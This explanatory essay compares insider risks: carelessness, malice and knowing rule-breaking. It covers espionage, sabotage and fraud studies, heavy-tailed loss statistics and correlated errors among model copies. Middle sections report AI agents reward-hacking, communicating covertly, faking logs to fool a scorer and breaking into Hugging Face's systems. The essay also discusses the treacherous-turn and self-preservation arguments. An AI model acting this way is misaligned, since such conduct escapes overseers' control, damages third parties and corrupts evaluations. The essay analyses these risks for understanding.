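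Two of Herbig's cases show what an experienced insider can do. Ana Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to the Cuban government for 17 years. Jim Nicholson spied for a much shorter time, from June 1994 until his arrest in November 1996. But the CIA had assigned him to train new officers, and he gave Russia the names and assignments of every trainee he had worked with. A careless officer might expose a colleague by leaving a file on a train, but it is hard to think of a slip that would expose a whole series of trainees to a hostile government without anyone noticing.

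Long service can also protect a spy from suspicion. At least six of the 150 kept their clearances after a new security screening while they were already spying. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people seek access to secrets in order to betray them, so agencies should put more effort into reassessing experienced staff. Like the database expert, a person may be entirely trustworthy when an organisation decides to trust them.

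The evidence on damage is weaker than the evidence on access. Nobody has put a reliable dollar figure on most of these cases, and Herbig and Wiskoff judged a spy's success partly by the public's impression of the harm. Their list of the most successful spies includes people with the highest clearances, but also two with none, Andrew Lee and James Harper, who each had a partner working for a government contractor. The databases also omit spies the authorities never caught or chose not to expose. Known espionage is rare, at about three new American spies a year between 1947 and 2015, so capable, trusted agents can be the greater risk only if each successful spy does a great deal of harm.

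### Competence joined to the wrong aim

The physicist Stephen Hawking applied this view to AI in a 2015 Reddit Q&A: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals didn't match theirs. He compared people to ants. An engineer running a hydroelectric scheme may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill.

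This argument depends on the premise that an agent can be competent without having good aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended that premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". If Bostrom is right, making a system more intelligent does not by itself improve its goals.

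In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a 2014 comment for the website Edge, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how a small omission in a goal can cause great harm. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values if this improves its score even slightly.

The same faulty goal can do much more harm in a capable program than in a weak one. For example, a program that schedules lorry drivers might have the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible. The goal doesn't mention rest, and drivers deliver nothing while they rest. A weak program might find slightly better routes and leave the drivers' breaks alone, but a stronger one would find that removing the breaks gains more time than any new route, and would remove them all.

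Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". In the same book he imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom argues more generally that many different goals would lead a capable agent to seek resources and protect itself from interference.

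The administrator at the defence manufacturer took the backup tapes because they would have let the company undo his attack. An AI agent with a faulty goal might disable a backup or a monitoring system for a similar reason, without any resentment. It would need only enough skill to work out that the safeguard was in its way, and enough access to remove it.

Bostrom also argued that a good record might be misleading. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with the wrong goal cooperates while it is weak, because its developers would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it acts on its real goal. The spies who kept their clearances are a rough human parallel. If an AI system could hide its goal this way, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong to expect a dangerous system to fail early, before it could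 do much harm.

Hawking, Russell and Bostrom were reasoning about possible systems, many far more capable than people, rather than reporting incidents. They concluded that if a very capable system has the wrong goal and enough access, its competence makes matters worse. That is hard to dispute, but an employer can't use it to estimate how likely a particular agent is to have the wrong goal. The argument is also strongest for a system that pursues the same goal across many situations. If a model's errors vary at random from one attempt to the next, there is no single wrong goal for greater competence to advance.

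### What studies of deliberate harm leave out

The studies of people can't show that malice does more harm than carelessness, because none of them includes careless insiders. Keeney and colleagues selected people who intended sabotage. ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources, and PERSEREC's researchers studied people who had committed or attempted espionage-related offences. An administrator who accidentally wiped a factory's software would not appear in any of these studies, even if the accident cost more than $10 million.

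The studies can compare malicious insiders only with one another. They give good reason to think a dishonest executive usually costs an employer more than a dishonest clerk. But a careless executive probably costs more than a careless clerk too, since a bad acquisition can lose far more than a mistyped invoice. Authority may increase the damage from both malice and mistakes. In that case, the fraud figures support supervising senior people closely, but they don't show whether employers should worry more about those people's dishonesty or their carelessness.

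The finding that 86% of saboteurs held technical posts doesn't show that technical staff are especially likely to become saboteurs. About 63% of the organisations in the sabotage study were in information and telecommunications, where many jobs are technical. The researchers also included only cases that involved the misuse of a network, a computer system or data, so they would have left out a warehouse worker who set fire to the stock. To find out whether technical staff are more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many technical staff in these organisations never attacked anything.

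Known cases can make insiders look more or less dangerous than they are, because not every incident is detected or reported. Keeney and colleagues warn that organisations may hide sabotage even from the police, and that cases in the news and the courts may not be typical. Small incidents are less likely to reach a court, so the known cases are probably more serious than average. But 76% of the known saboteurs tried to conceal their identity or their actions, and some insiders have presumably succeeded. People tend to notice sabotage when a system stops working, but a typical fraud in the ACFE study lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and a careful spy may leave no trace.

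### Frauds by ordinary staff

*Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), from the same research programme as the sabotage study, poses a more direct challenge. It covers 23 incidents involving 26 insiders: 15 frauds, four thefts of intellectual property and four cases of sabotage. Only 23% of the insiders held technical posts, fewer than the 31% in service jobs, and in 87% of the incidents they used simple, legitimate commands. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004) attributes most of the cases to people with minimal technical skills.

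One of the frauds shows how little skill an insider may need. Two credit union employees took money to delete bad entries from people's credit reports and add invented good ones. Altering credit reports was part of their normal work, so they had no controls to break through. The fraud cost more than $215,000.

Technical staff did carry out all four acts of sabotage in the banking study, and Cappelli and colleagues later found the same pattern in a study of 116 cases. These included 54 cases of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of information theft, with some cases in more than one category. Saboteurs were typically former employees from highly technical posts who wanted revenge, while fraudsters were typically current employees in jobs that were neither technical nor managerial, who logged in with their own passwords during working hours. Over half of those who stole information held technical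 posts.

Fraud was also more common than sabotage in the studies that covered a whole sector. It accounted for 15 of the 23 banking incidents, and *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Government Sector* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) counted 21 frauds among 36 incidents. If these sectors are typical, the most common malicious insider is an ordinary employee who wants money rather than an embittered expert.

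Defenders of the view can reply that these early studies counted incidents, while their claim is about severity. In the ACFE figures, ordinary employees and managers commit equal shares of the frauds, but the median loss from the managers' frauds is two and a half times as large. In one of the banking cases, auditors raised concerns about a star currency trader, who was hiding losses of more than $600 million, and management told them to stop in case he became frustrated and left. A bank clerk would probably not have been protected in the same way.

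They can also argue that technical skill is the wrong test of competence, because knowing how the bank works matters more for fraud. In 70% of the banking incidents, the insiders exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications or procedures, such as the rules for overriding a check. One insider avoided acting at the end of each month, quarter and year, when he knew auditors were most likely to look.

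This second reply goes too far if it counts every clerk who knows the office routine as "capable". Almost any insider who manages to steal something would then qualify, and the claim would be true by definition. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that ordinary staff commit many of the deliberate offences, while seniority or control over a whole system makes the largest losses possible.

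## The case that the worst risk is a capable agent breaking rules to finish its task

An employee who switches off a security control to meet a deadline knows she is breaking a rule but means no harm, so she is neither careless nor malicious. People who see this kind of rule-breaking as the worst risk argue that it could be nearly as common as carelessness and, in a capable agent, nearly as damaging as sabotage. Malice is rare because it needs a motive such as greed or a grievance, but almost every job contains obstacles that tempt people to break a rule. And as the PocketOS case showed, an agent set on finishing its task may find and use access that nobody gave it.

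### Why people knowingly break rules

The British psychologist James Reason separated errors from violations in his book *Human Error* (1990). An error is an action that doesn't go as intended, either because the person slips while carrying out a sound plan or because the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice. Reason treated sabotage as a further case, in which the person also intends the damage.

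In a survey published the same year, Reason and his colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. Errors and violations formed separate statistical groups. Violations became less common with age but errors did not, and men reported more violations than women. The team concluded that errors come from the way people process information, while violations have more to do with motives and social pressures. If so, training that reduces errors may do little about violations. But the drivers reported their own behaviour, and the survey didn't measure how much damage the errors or violations did.

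*Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) surveyed people who use computers at work about knowingly breaking security policy without malicious intent. Their attitudes to violations depended on how much a violation would help them do their job and how risky it seemed. Workgroup norms and "perceived identity match", or how well the act fitted their view of themselves, affected their attitudes and intentions. On this model, an employee is more likely to email a confidential file home if it saves an evening's work, seems safe and is normal in her office. The survey measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do.

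Some employees go further and act unethically for their employer's benefit. Umphress and Bingham (2011) call this "unethical pro-organizational behavior" in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*. *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* gives the examples of destroying incriminating files and giving the public exaggerated information. Umphress and Bingham proposed that good relations with an employer and a strong sense of belonging can lead to such acts through "neutralization", in which people overlook the moral side of their actions.

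A year before the 2011 paper set out its theory, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell tested part of it in two field studies, reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010). They found that the link between identifying with an employer and acting unethically for it depended on how strongly people believed in returning favours. A later study of professional workers, *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, cast doubt on the role of identification, but did find more of this behaviour among people who tended towards moral disengagement, or finding ways to excuse conduct they would normally condemn. *Egoistic norms, organizational identification, and the perceived ethicality of unethical pro-organizational behavior* (2020) proposes that employees are more likely to act this way when they believe it is right.

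If loyal employees break rules too, an employer that watches only for resentful staff will miss some rule-breakers. But these studies examined why people break rules and didn't compare the resulting losses with those from carelessness or sabotage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest evidence about AI agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Unlike simulated tests of misaligned agents, the attack affected another company's working systems, and nobody had planned it.

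OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that weakness and said that other approaches would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access, and intended them to work separately. It also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, in order to measure the models' full ability.

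An experimental model drove most of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that also took part.

On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages through a shared service that supplied them with software. They also found a way to reach the internet through this service. They then got into Hugging Face using publicly exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws in the company's systems.

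Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data into public datasets, and obtained credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging platform. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

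The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services and took over a program a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, and didn't estimate the attack's financial cost in its reports.

### Warnings before the attack

The first known request on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble several times before the company stopped the tests.

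| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI now says that some early signals should have led to an earlier response |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
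| 4–5 July | An outage, followed by evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff stopped the active ExploitGym tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Responders had already identified the board on 27 June, so the company had the information it needed, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests didn't have all of it.

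Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

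### The causes that OpenAI reports

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking during training. In one exercise, it told an agent to publish a post with a particular date as its update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. Rewarding these successes probably made the model more likely to try similar methods in the ExploitGym tests.

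The agents' persistence made this worse. Many tried increasingly risky methods instead of reporting that they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

ExploitGym estimates that agents can't complete about 30% to 40% of its tasks using the intended weakness. OpenAI's models produced correct answers to all but 22%, so either that estimate is too high or the models reached some answers in unintended ways.

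Training also contributed to the agents' communication. OpenAI trains models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it found that agents without the tool had in rare cases left notes for one another in shared systems. Training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

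Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. This looks similar to the effect of workgroup norms in Guo and colleagues' survey, but that doesn't show that the agents felt anything like loyalty or social pressure.

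### Where the independent investigation differs

OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The experimental model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

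Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI mainly about what the agents were looking for. In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym, and its August account still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the scoring worked seemed to matter more. The agents had already found a cheat that produced the right flag for any task, within four hours according to Greenblatt (2026). But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag immediately.

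The investigators used an AI model to analyse the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model linked 97 of them to an interest in the scorer and 89 to a search for solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels closely and noted that the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents trying to satisfy the imagined check, so the accounts differ partly in emphasis.

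The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents successfully faked part of the record of their actions. These fakes were small tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

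OpenAI gives several examples of agents that refused to take part or objected to particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. That group excludes any agents that read the board and left at once, so the figure may understate how many refused. The investigators also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

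Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help other agents. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their programs, or ended their runs early to send back information about the scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget wrote "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing to such an experiment. This doesn't fit the idea of an agent that breaks rules only to finish its own task, because by then some agents were working for the group's goal.

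OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, though the investigators say they noted anything withheld that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the work should therefore not be called independent. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own research.

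### Evidence that the agents broke rules knowingly

Before joining the attack, agents often wrote that it was outside their task. One described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These notes come from the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they produce while working. They are better evidence than the explanation Replit's agent gave after deleting a database, because the agents wrote them before acting and without being asked to explain themselves. The notes show that the agents had processed the relevant limit, so forgetfulness is unlikely to explain these cases, though they don't prove that the agents understood rules as people do.

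### Incompetence, misalignment or neglect

The incident can reasonably be called incompetence. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and the attack did not improve their scores. One group also blocked another's work with automated messages and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

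A better-informed agent would have submitted its flag on the first evening and had no need to attack Hugging Face. But it would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have mistaken the result for real skill. The agents were also competent enough to find unknown flaws in two companies' systems. So incompetence explains why they continued for so long, but not why they were willing to cross limits they had identified.

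Misalignment explains that willingness better. The agents used their abilities in ways that conflicted with what OpenAI intended, and OpenAI calls their actions misaligned. OpenAI also has evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour, so the term helps explain the actions as well as describe them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

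However, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and supporting software from its public products. This dependence on the setting makes it less likely that the model was pursuing a fixed harmful goal.

The incident also strengthens the case for blaming organisational neglect. OpenAI left off safeguards that might have prevented the attack, gave agents tasks that no model had solved, and restarted testing after agents had taken over a shared service. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a manager gave staff impossible targets, removed their supervisors and overlooked repeated warnings, most people would hold the manager largely responsible if the staff cheated.

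Responsibility is a separate question from what the agents did. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that hacking law depends on whether someone acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A company can lack that intention even when its agents recognise in their reasoning that the attack is unauthorised. Neglect explains why the agents could attack and why nobody stopped them sooner, while the training evidence helps explain why they did. The incident is best described as misaligned agents knowingly breaking rules and OpenAI failing to contain them.

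It is less clear that this makes rule-breaking the worst risk. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, but Hugging Face had never trusted them with anything. As in the PocketOS case, the limits on the agents' initial access were not enough. But the agents' aims limited the damage. One found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back, citing the ethical risk. A saboteur with the same access would have had a reason to do so.

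With equal skill and access, an agent that wants to cause harm is probably more dangerous than one that wants to finish a task. But those that break rules to finish a task could still cause more harm overall if they are much more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case of misbehaviour, but nobody can calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they completed normally.

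## Many small losses against a few very large ones

The three views differ first over which incidents to judge the risk by. People who think carelessness is the greater risk usually compare everyday incidents, which are frequent and have a known average cost. Those who worry more about capable insiders point to rare disasters that an average can hide. Part of this disagreement can be settled with arithmetic.

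### How much malice would have to cost

In the Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey, the average organisation had 13.8 careless incidents and 6.3 malicious ones a year. A malicious incident would have to cost about 2.2 times as much as a careless one (13.8 ÷ 6.3) for the two kinds to cost the same in total.

careless total = 13.8 × $747,107 ≈ $10.3 million

break-even cost of a malicious incident = $10.3 million ÷ 6.3 ≈ $1.64 million

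The survey's average for a malicious incident is only $742,125, so malicious incidents cost each organisation about $5.6 million a year less than careless ones. Across all 354 organisations, the gap is about $2 billion a year. One extra malicious loss of $2 billion each year, or 20 of $100 million, would close it. Because the survey mostly counts response costs, it can't show whether such losses are missing. The calculation also assumes that no careless disasters are missing.

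### How fraud losses concentrate at the top

ACFE's fraud figures show how a small group of cases can account for much of the total loss. The totals below are the number of cases at each rank multiplied by the average loss.

| Rank | Cases | Average loss | Cases × average | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 838 | $890,000 | $746 million | 42% | 24% |
| Manager | 845 | $1,183,000 | $1,000 million | 42% | 32% |
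| Owner or executive | 333 | $4,198,000 | $1,398 million | 17% | 44% |

Owners and executives committed about a sixth of the frauds and caused nearly half of the losses.

The averages would be higher if ACFE had not capped the extreme values. It lowered every loss in the top 2.5% to the value at the 97.5th percentile and raised every loss in the bottom 2.5% to the value at the 2.5th. Raising the smallest losses barely changes the total, but lowering the 60 or so largest could reduce it a great deal. Even after capping, the average loss from an ordinary employee's fraud ($890,000) was larger than the losses in three-quarters of such frauds.

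Capping probably understates the executives' share, because they commit more of the very large frauds. But a single case could reverse the ranking, since employees can cause very large losses too. The trader who lost Société Générale $7.2 billion in 2008 was an employee. If ACFE's data had included a loss of that size and counted it in full, employees' share of losses would have risen from 24% to about 77%.

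### How a heavy tail works

Measuring one more person hardly changes the average height of a thousand people, but one more loss can double the average of a thousand losses. Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with a power law:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is above 1, the worst fraction p of incidents accounts for p^(1 − 1/a) of all losses. With an exponent of 1.2, the worst 1% of incidents account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the total. With an exponent of 2, they account for 0.01^(1/2), or 10%.

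The table shows what this means for two companies whose smallest loss is $10,000.

| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $17,800 | $14,100 |
| Average loss | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss exceeded once in 100 incidents | $464,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss exceeded once in 1,000 incidents | $3.2 million | $316,000 |
| Share of losses from the worst 1% | 46% | 10% |

A typical week would look much the same at both companies. The first company's manager might have to see hundreds of incidents before noticing that its average loss was three times the second's.

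At an exponent of 1 or below, the theoretical average loss is infinite. No company can lose an infinite amount, but in practice the average tends to keep rising as more incidents come in, because each new record loss is big enough to pull it up.

### Why one year of data can mislead

Suppose that one organisation in every 1,000 loses $1 billion to a malicious insider each year. The average cost is then $1 million per organisation per year. A one-year survey of 354 organisations has about a 70% chance (0.999^354) of including no such loss. If it includes one, that case adds $2.8 million to the survey's average. The survey would therefore either miss the cost entirely or report nearly three times the true figure, even if every participant answered accurately.

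The four-week estimates behind the Ponemon Institute's 2020 figures had the same weakness. A period that short is even more likely to miss a disaster, and scaling the results up to a year would exaggerate any disaster it included.

Totals can also swing by chance over longer periods. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed about ten years of publicly reported American data breaches and found no trend in their size or frequency. One industry report had implied that exposed records nearly quadrupled between 2012 and 2013. When the researchers simulated breaches with the underlying pattern held constant, jumps of that size happened in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

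A company trying to tell whether its insider losses are getting worse has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its yearly total may depend mainly on whether one very bad incident happened that year.

### What breach and loss records show

Edwards and his colleagues also separated negligent breaches, such as lost laptops and records sent to the wrong person, from malicious ones, such as hacking, card fraud and leaks by insiders who acted on purpose.

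| | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,412 | 781 |
| Median records exposed | 383 | 3,141 |
| Breaches of 500,000 records or more | 121 | 93 |

The median malicious breach exposed about eight times as many records as the median negligent one, and negligent breaches were less than twice as common. These figures don't show that malice did more harm overall, because a heavy-tailed total depends mainly on the largest cases, and a median is almost no guide to those. Malicious breaches were more likely to be very large (12% against 9%), but negligence caused more of the very large breaches because it caused more breaches altogether.

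These figures are only indirect evidence about insiders, because outside hackers caused 469 of the malicious breaches and insiders only 282. The number of records is also a rough measure of harm, since the theft of a million email addresses may do less damage than the theft of one weapon design.

Two newer studies compare financial losses. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) draws on several commercial and public databases. It too combines insiders with outside attackers in the malicious group. Its tail index is the same quantity as the exponent above.

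| Database | Kind | Incidents with known loss | Median loss | Average loss | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen | Malicious | 2,476 | $150,000 | $17.8 million | 0.90 |
| Advisen | Negligent | 357 | $120,000 | $15.2 million | 0.64 |
| SAS | Malicious | 1,451 | $1.23 million | $27.2 million | 0.97 |
| SAS | Negligent | 516 | $2.70 million | $57.2 million | 1.15 |

The kind that costs more on average in one database costs less in the other. SAS includes only losses above $100,000, and Eling and colleagues suggest that Advisen contains more accidental disclosures, which tend to be cheap. Both kinds have very heavy tails, and in Advisen the average loss is more than 100 times the median. The margins of error for the tail indexes overlap in both databases, so the data don't show that either kind has the heavier tail.

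Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, give the best support for judging malice by its worst cases. They studied 3,705 American incidents from Advisen, controlling for incident type, firm size, sector and year. Malicious incidents typically cost 66% less than other incidents, but at the very top of the range they cost more. The researchers infer that firms stop most attackers early, but that an attacker who gets past the defences can do extensive damage.

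That result is fragile because it was statistically significant only at the 99.5th percentile, and fewer than 20 of the 3,705 incidents lie above that level. Eling and colleagues, working partly from the same database, report more extreme events from negligence than from malice. They suggest that a malicious attacker usually targets particular data, while a fault in a company's own processes can affect everything those processes handle.

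The records therefore don't support the idea that carelessness causes only the small losses and malice the large ones. Carelessness has its own disasters.

### The largest known losses

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had lost €4.9 billion (about $7.2 billion at the time). Kerviel had secretly bet about €50 billion on European share indexes, more than the bank was worth. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, so the bank's systems showed little overall risk. He knew how the bank checked trades because he had worked in the department that processed them.

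Luck greatly affected the size of the loss. At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding a profit of nearly €1.5 billion. The bank discovered his positions in mid-January and sold them over three days in a falling market.

This case is a poor example of what a malicious insider can do, though people usually cite it as one. Kerviel took little or none of the money for himself, though he hoped for a bigger bonus. He said he had been trying to make money for the bank and that his superiors had knowingly ignored what he was doing. A court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and misuse of the bank's computers. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed so much to the loss. He knowingly broke rules and hid it, but there is little sign that he wanted to harm his employer. The case supports the third view at least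 as well as the second.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, suffered one of the best-documented disasters caused by carelessness. In the summer of 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began running a disused program. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

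The damage from CrowdStrike's error was of the same order as the damage Kerviel caused. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent an update containing 21 pieces of data to software designed to handle 20, and a fault in its checking program let the mistake through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

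| Case | Immediate cause | Loss | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale, 2008 | Hidden, unauthorised trades | $7.2 billion | The bank |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Software missing from one server | More than $460 million | The firm |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | About $5.4 billion at large US companies alone | Its customers |

Kerviel's loss was about 16 times Knight's and fell on one company, while the CrowdStrike losses were spread across its customers. The deliberate case was therefore the worst for a single victim. But these are a few famous events, and when losses are heavy-tailed, the largest so far depends heavily on chance. Before the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, someone comparing only Kerviel and Knight would have thought malice far more dangerous than carelessness.

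Losses as large as Société Générale's are also too rare to reverse the Ponemon ranking. To close the $5.6 million gap on their own, they would have to hit about one in every 1,300 organisations each year, but only a handful of rogue traders are known to have lost even $1 billion. If malice does cost the average company more than carelessness, most of the difference must come from smaller losses that are harder to see, such as stolen designs and undetected fraud.

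Even so, Knight's average error in the years before 2012 would have told its owners almost nothing about the one that ended its independence.

### Whether the worst accidents needed wide access

In all three cases, one person or program could affect a huge amount of money or equipment before anything stopped it. Knight's server could send orders straight to the stock market, and the firm had no automatic limit to cut it off once losses passed a set amount. CrowdStrike could change software on millions of computers at once, and it sent this kind of update to all its customers together rather than trying it on a few first.

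Kerviel's case shows that access on paper can differ from access in practice. His whole trading desk had a limit of €125 million, but it applied to the risk left after offsetting trades. His fictitious trades kept that figure low, so he could commit the bank to hundreds of times the limit.

The worst accidents needed very wide access, just as the worst betrayal did, and that access explains the size of these losses better than intent does. The accidents support the second view in one respect, because Knight and CrowdStrike were expert firms and others had let them connect directly to important systems for that reason. CISA's definition of an insider includes vendors, so CrowdStrike was a capable trusted agent of every customer whose systems it crashed, though it caused the crashes through carelessness rather than malice.

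Intent seems to matter more for how long a fault lasts. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, even if their first response was bad. Kerviel deflected questions for more than a year. Deliberate concealment gives a loss time to grow, so an accident has to spread very quickly to do as much damage.

### When many copies make the same mistake

Software spreads mistakes quickly because every copy has the same fault. An employee who misreads an instruction usually does so alone, and a colleague may notice. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one AI model, many of them may misread the same instruction at once.

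Suppose each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of making a mistake that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year whether or not the mistakes are linked. If they are independent, the company will usually have zero to three mistakes a year, and more than five only about once in 1,700 years. If all the copies fail together, the company loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other. Someone surveying such companies would almost always conclude that their agents were harmless.

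Real models fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters got the same questions wrong. The correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

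effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. An employer who has ten copies check one another's work may therefore get little more than one opinion.

Mixing models from different developers helps, but only to a limited extent. The same experiments found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*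 (2025), errors are more alike among larger models and among models from the same company.

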